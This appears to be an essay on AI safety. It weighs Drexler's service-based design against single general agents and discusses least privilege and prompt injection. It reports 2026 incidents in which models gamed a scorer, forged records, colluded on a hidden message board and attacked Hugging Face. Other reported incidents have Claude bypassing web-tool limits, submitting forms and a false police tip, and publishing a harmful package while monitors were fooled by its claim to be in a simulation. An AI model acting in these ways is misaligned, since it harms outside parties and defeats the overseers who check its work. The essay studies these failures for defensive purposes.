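Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services. Many researchers at the time instead pictured highly advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. A service "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time", according to *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong. An agent with open-ended goals, by contrast, has no natural stopping point.

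*Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019), a summary of Drexler's report, gives translation and medical diagnosis as examples of services. Developing new AI can also be a service, so the collection of services can keep improving even though no single system improves itself.

To compile the list of directors, one service might find company filings, another might extract the names, and a third might check the dates. All three stop when the list is finished. A service with such a small job has little use for extra money or computers, and if it still goes wrong, its limited resources restrict what it can do. People decide which services to combine and for what purpose, so no single system needs a broad goal.

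Separate services can also check one another, but only if they don't collude, for example by approving each other's bad work. Drexler thought developers could readily prevent collusion by using many systems that have different knowledge and roles and no shared memory of past dealings.

Later developments in AI weaken this part of the argument. In 2019 a translation system and a diagnosis system were usually different models, and neither could do the other's job. Today a developer can make both by giving one general model two sets of instructions. Each system is assigned a narrow task but keeps the model's broad abilities, and both share any flaws the model has.

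### Few permissions and readable messages

The engineering version of the idea doesn't depend on how AI develops. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access it needs for its job. In the directors team, the subagents that read web pages might be unable to send email, and the agent that emails the finished list might be unable to open web pages.

Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to email the company's contracts to a stranger. A general agent that can browse, read contracts and send email could carry out the instruction by itself. A subagent that can only browse might also try to follow it, but it has no access to the contracts or to an email account.

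However, the subagent might copy the instruction into its report, and the agent with the email account might then follow it. If agents can send each other any message, the team can in effect do whatever any of its members can do. A strict message format reduces this risk. If a report may contain only a name, a company, a date and a web address, a simple program can reject everything else. But the subagent then can't mention anything unexpected, such as a director who is about to resign.

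Messages between agents also give people something to inspect. A single agent leaves a record of its reasoning and actions, but it doesn't have to explain its findings to anyone until it has finished. Agents on a team have to tell each other at least some of what they know as they work. Their messages help with oversight only if people can understand them and have time to read them.

A single agent can have narrow permissions too. The program that runs it can grant access to the contracts for one step and withdraw it before the next. But the text of the contracts stays in the agent's history, so a malicious web page could still get the agent to reveal it. Dividing the work has an advantage here, because a second agent with its own context has never seen the contracts.

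### Will general agents win anyway?

Drexler argued that an all-purpose agent would offer little that a full set of services did not. The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued nearly the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI gives answers or recommendations and leaves people to act on them. Branwen argued that agents would outcompete such tools for two reasons. First, waiting for a person's approval is slow and expensive, so companies that let AI act for itself would do better. Second, an agent can choose which information to gather, which experiments to run and how long to think, so it would become more capable than a system that only processes what people give it.

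The popularity of coding agents supports the economic argument. But narrow agents also act on their own, so Branwen's argument mainly challenges the parts of Drexler's proposal where a person chooses the next service. An orchestrator can make that choice faster. When it does, the services together pursue a broad goal without a person at each step, even if every service remains narrow.

Ngo (2019) raises a related objection in *Comments on CAIS*. Ngo agrees that AI services will surpass people in many areas before any single AI surpasses them in general, but expects the services to converge into something like a single agent with goals, and thinks Drexler underestimates this. Even if Drexler is right about the early stages, the proposal may be a less accurate description of the period when AI becomes truly dangerous.

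Large projects in 2026 fit both Drexler's description and Ngo's. Each worker in Cursor's browser project did one small task and reported back, much like one of Drexler's services. Together, the planners and workers pursued one large goal for a week, which is closer to what Ngo expected. The safety of such a system depends a great deal on the planners, and limiting the workers does not limit the planners' goals.

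Companies also gain little performance from keeping agents narrow, since a general agent with the right skills often does as well as a team of specialists. A company that uses narrow agents because they are easier to control may therefore have to accept higher costs or slower work than its competitors.

### One record and one place to intervene

A single agent may also be easier to control, because it has one history to read, one set of permissions to check and one process to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic safeguard that detects when a model aggressively tries to escape a testing environment. The safeguard blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That should end the attempt if the model is working alone, but in a team, other agents may already have what they need to continue.

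Groups also have problems that a lone agent can't have. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three:

- Miscoordination: agents want the same outcome but fail to work together, like the pairs in CooperBench that broke each other's code.
- Conflict: agents with different goals harm each other or third parties, for example when two companies' agents compete for the same scarce supplies.
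- Collusion: agents cooperate when people need them not to, for example when pricing agents that should compete keep prices high.

Collusion between agents is the most serious failure for oversight because it defeats the checks Drexler relied on. Miscoordination, by contrast, can even make a harmful group less effective. Hammond and colleagues also warn of emergent agency, in which a group shows abilities or goals that none of its members has alone.

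*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, develops this concern by suggesting that general ability might first appear in a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. Suppose one agent is good at finding weaknesses in software, another at writing programs and a third at obtaining computers to run them on. Safety tests of each agent on its own might find nothing alarming, even though the three together could carry out a serious attack.

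Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose safeguards for the group as a whole. Agents would deal with one another in a controlled market, partly or fully closed off from the outside world, with human oversight, reputations and transaction records. The researchers agree with Drexler that general ability may come from many limited systems, but they don't assume that this makes it safe. Their proposal is still largely untested.

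### A hundred agents with a 1 per cent error rate

Large numbers make rare errors likely. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious error, the chance that at least one of them makes such an error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent.

A single agent that does all 100 jobs, with the same 1 per cent risk in each, also has a 63 per cent chance of at least one serious error, so this calculation isn't by itself an argument for using one agent. The risk comes from the amount of work, and dividing the work among agents adds risk only if the agents create new errors by working together.

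Dividing the work can reduce the damage from each error. Suppose 100 agents handle a company's 100,000 customer records, and on average one of them makes a serious error, which exposes every record that agent can open. One error exposes all 100,000 records if every agent can open them all, but the average loss is 1,000 records if each agent can open only its own 1,000.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unrealistic for copies of one model. Suppose a flaw in the model has a 0.5 per cent chance of making all 100 agents fail at once, and separate errors account for the rest of each agent's 1 per cent chance of failure.

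| What each agent can open | Type of error | Chance of at least one error | Average records exposed | Chance of exposing every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 records | Independent | 63% | 63,400 | 63% |
| Its own 1,000 records | Independent | 63% | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| All 100,000 records | Partly shared | 40% | 39,900 | 40% |
| Its own 1,000 records | Partly shared | 40% | 1,000 | 0.5% |

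When agents share flaws, more of their errors happen together, so an error somewhere in the group is less likely. But when the agents have limited permissions, shared flaws raise the chance of losing every record from practically zero to 1 in 200. The average loss stays at 1,000 records, so a company that looks only at averages would miss this added risk.

Copies of a model can repeat the same error. In September 2026, Anthropic described a hacking exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company. A real company had the same name, and the exercise's computers were connected to the internet by mistake. Four separate runs attacked the real company. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.

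Shared flaws also weaken checking, because a reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent it checks can miss the same errors. Drexler's condition that the services differ from one another is therefore very important.

### The incident of July 2026

OpenAI unintentionally tested the separation of agents in July 2026, when it started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent received one program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation.

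The main account from outside the company is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another through a shared internal service and set up a message board on it. Between July 8 and 13, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

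The incident began with tasks that had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents. One asked for help, and 53 agents posted more than a thousand messages within three hours.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they thought an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag they had obtained dishonestly, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find information about how the scorer worked. Hundreds of agents were trying to get around this check, but OpenAI was not checking the records in this way.

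Several of these agents soon became orchestrators, although no one had assigned them that role. One sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced to that orchestrator. The agents also developed rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing each other's plans, although they sometimes broke them.

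### Were the agents really separate?

The agents ran separately and had separate contexts, but they had much in common. About 95 per cent were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had similar tasks and used the same internal service.

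Of the 533 agents METR looked at that were already on the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. If each had decided independently, such agreement would require every agent to be strongly inclined to join from the start. Influence from other agents is part of the explanation. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned wanting to help the group. METR didn't check these classifications in detail.

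The copies did not all behave alike. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, while others had ethical doubts but carried on. There were tens of thousands of agents, so at least 20,000, and no more than about 6 per cent of them ever used the board. A tendency that appears in 6 per cent of agents is still a concern for developers when those agents can find one another.

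Blocking one means of communication didn't stop the agents from communicating for long. OpenAI had found that earlier agents were misusing the same service, and on July 6 it replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased their messages. The agents that were started on July 7 had two new message boards by the end of July 8.

Stopping an agent did not necessarily stop its work either. The agent that founded the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer became the coordinator. Agents with little budget left had less to lose, so coordinators recruited them for risky experiments that could ruin the agents' own tasks. Limiting each agent's resources therefore did not limit the project in the way Drexler's proposal would suggest.

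Stopping many agents at once may have been more effective. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all eleven that METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR could not determine why they stopped. Activity on the board then fell sharply, though this may also have been because the attack had produced little information about the scorer.

### Could people read what the agents wrote?

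The messages on the message board were strings of abbreviations and task names, which the investigators found hard to interpret without a lot of context. Other agents often seemed to understand them at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. A written record should in principle make a team of agents easier to oversee, but agents can write in ordinary letters and words and still be hard for people to follow.

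The investigators also had too much to read in their six days on site. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens long. They used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits to have other agents analyse the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation.

METR reports that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had described a harmful change to Hugging Face's code in misleadingly harmless terms, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had, if anything, been too critical, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying, but could not rule it out.

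This is a practical example of the problem with letting copies check one another. The copies may not need to collude deliberately, since a reviewer that sympathises with the agent under review can miss the same things. Anthropic has also studied models that act against a user's instructions, and lists protecting another model as a possible motive.

Agents had made about 7 per cent of the records show something other than what they had done. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people. But a developer that relies on agents' records for oversight has to keep them where the agents can't alter them.

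### Were the agents narrow?

Each agent's assignment was about as narrow as Drexler could have wanted. The agent had one program to attack and one permitted way to attack it, and under its instructions any other method would count as a failure. The agents understood this, and some wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. The incident is good evidence that a narrow assignment alone does not confine an agent.

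It is much weaker evidence about teams whose permissions are narrow too. These agents could reach a shared service, found ways onto the internet and in some cases ran for days. They had been assigned to hack something, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally block that. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly. A subagent that looks up directors, can open only company filings and stops after ten minutes would have far fewer opportunities to do harm, and less reason to look for them.

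The incident also had no comparison group, so it can't show that a thousand agents are more dangerous than one agent with the same total budget. METR believes the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent probably could not have achieved alone. In particular, some experiments required one agent to risk its own task so that others could learn from the result. But METR cautions that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

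METR's investigation was also limited. METR looked mainly at one week, could not run new tests on the main model and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. If so, training agents to collaborate could make them harder to keep separate.

### Single agents that exceeded their limits

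Agents working alone also break rules. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

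In one case, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The cases in the report required neither a team of agents nor an especially capable model, and Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact.

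The four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment were more serious, and each involved agents working alone. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not.

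This was not easy to detect even with a single record. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed a set that contained one of the four incidents. It later extended the search to 481 million. In testing, some new monitors that read a model's reasoning failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch this kind of behaviour reliably.

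The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, ten independent runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one such action, even if the agents never communicated.

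Single agents and groups thus exceeded their limits in similar circumstances. Most of the serious cases occurred in hacking tests where the agents had more access than the task required, or than the developer realised. The group in July was much larger, harder to investigate and able to continue when individual members stopped. Giving the agents less access would have helped in either case. Haiku could not have sent the false tip if it had been unable to submit forms.

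Such limits have to be enforced outside the agent, because Claude got around the restrictions on its web tool by using another website. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off all live web access in its internal evaluations after the October findings. This prevents a repeat in those tests, but Anthropic can no longer use them to observe how Claude behaves on the live web.
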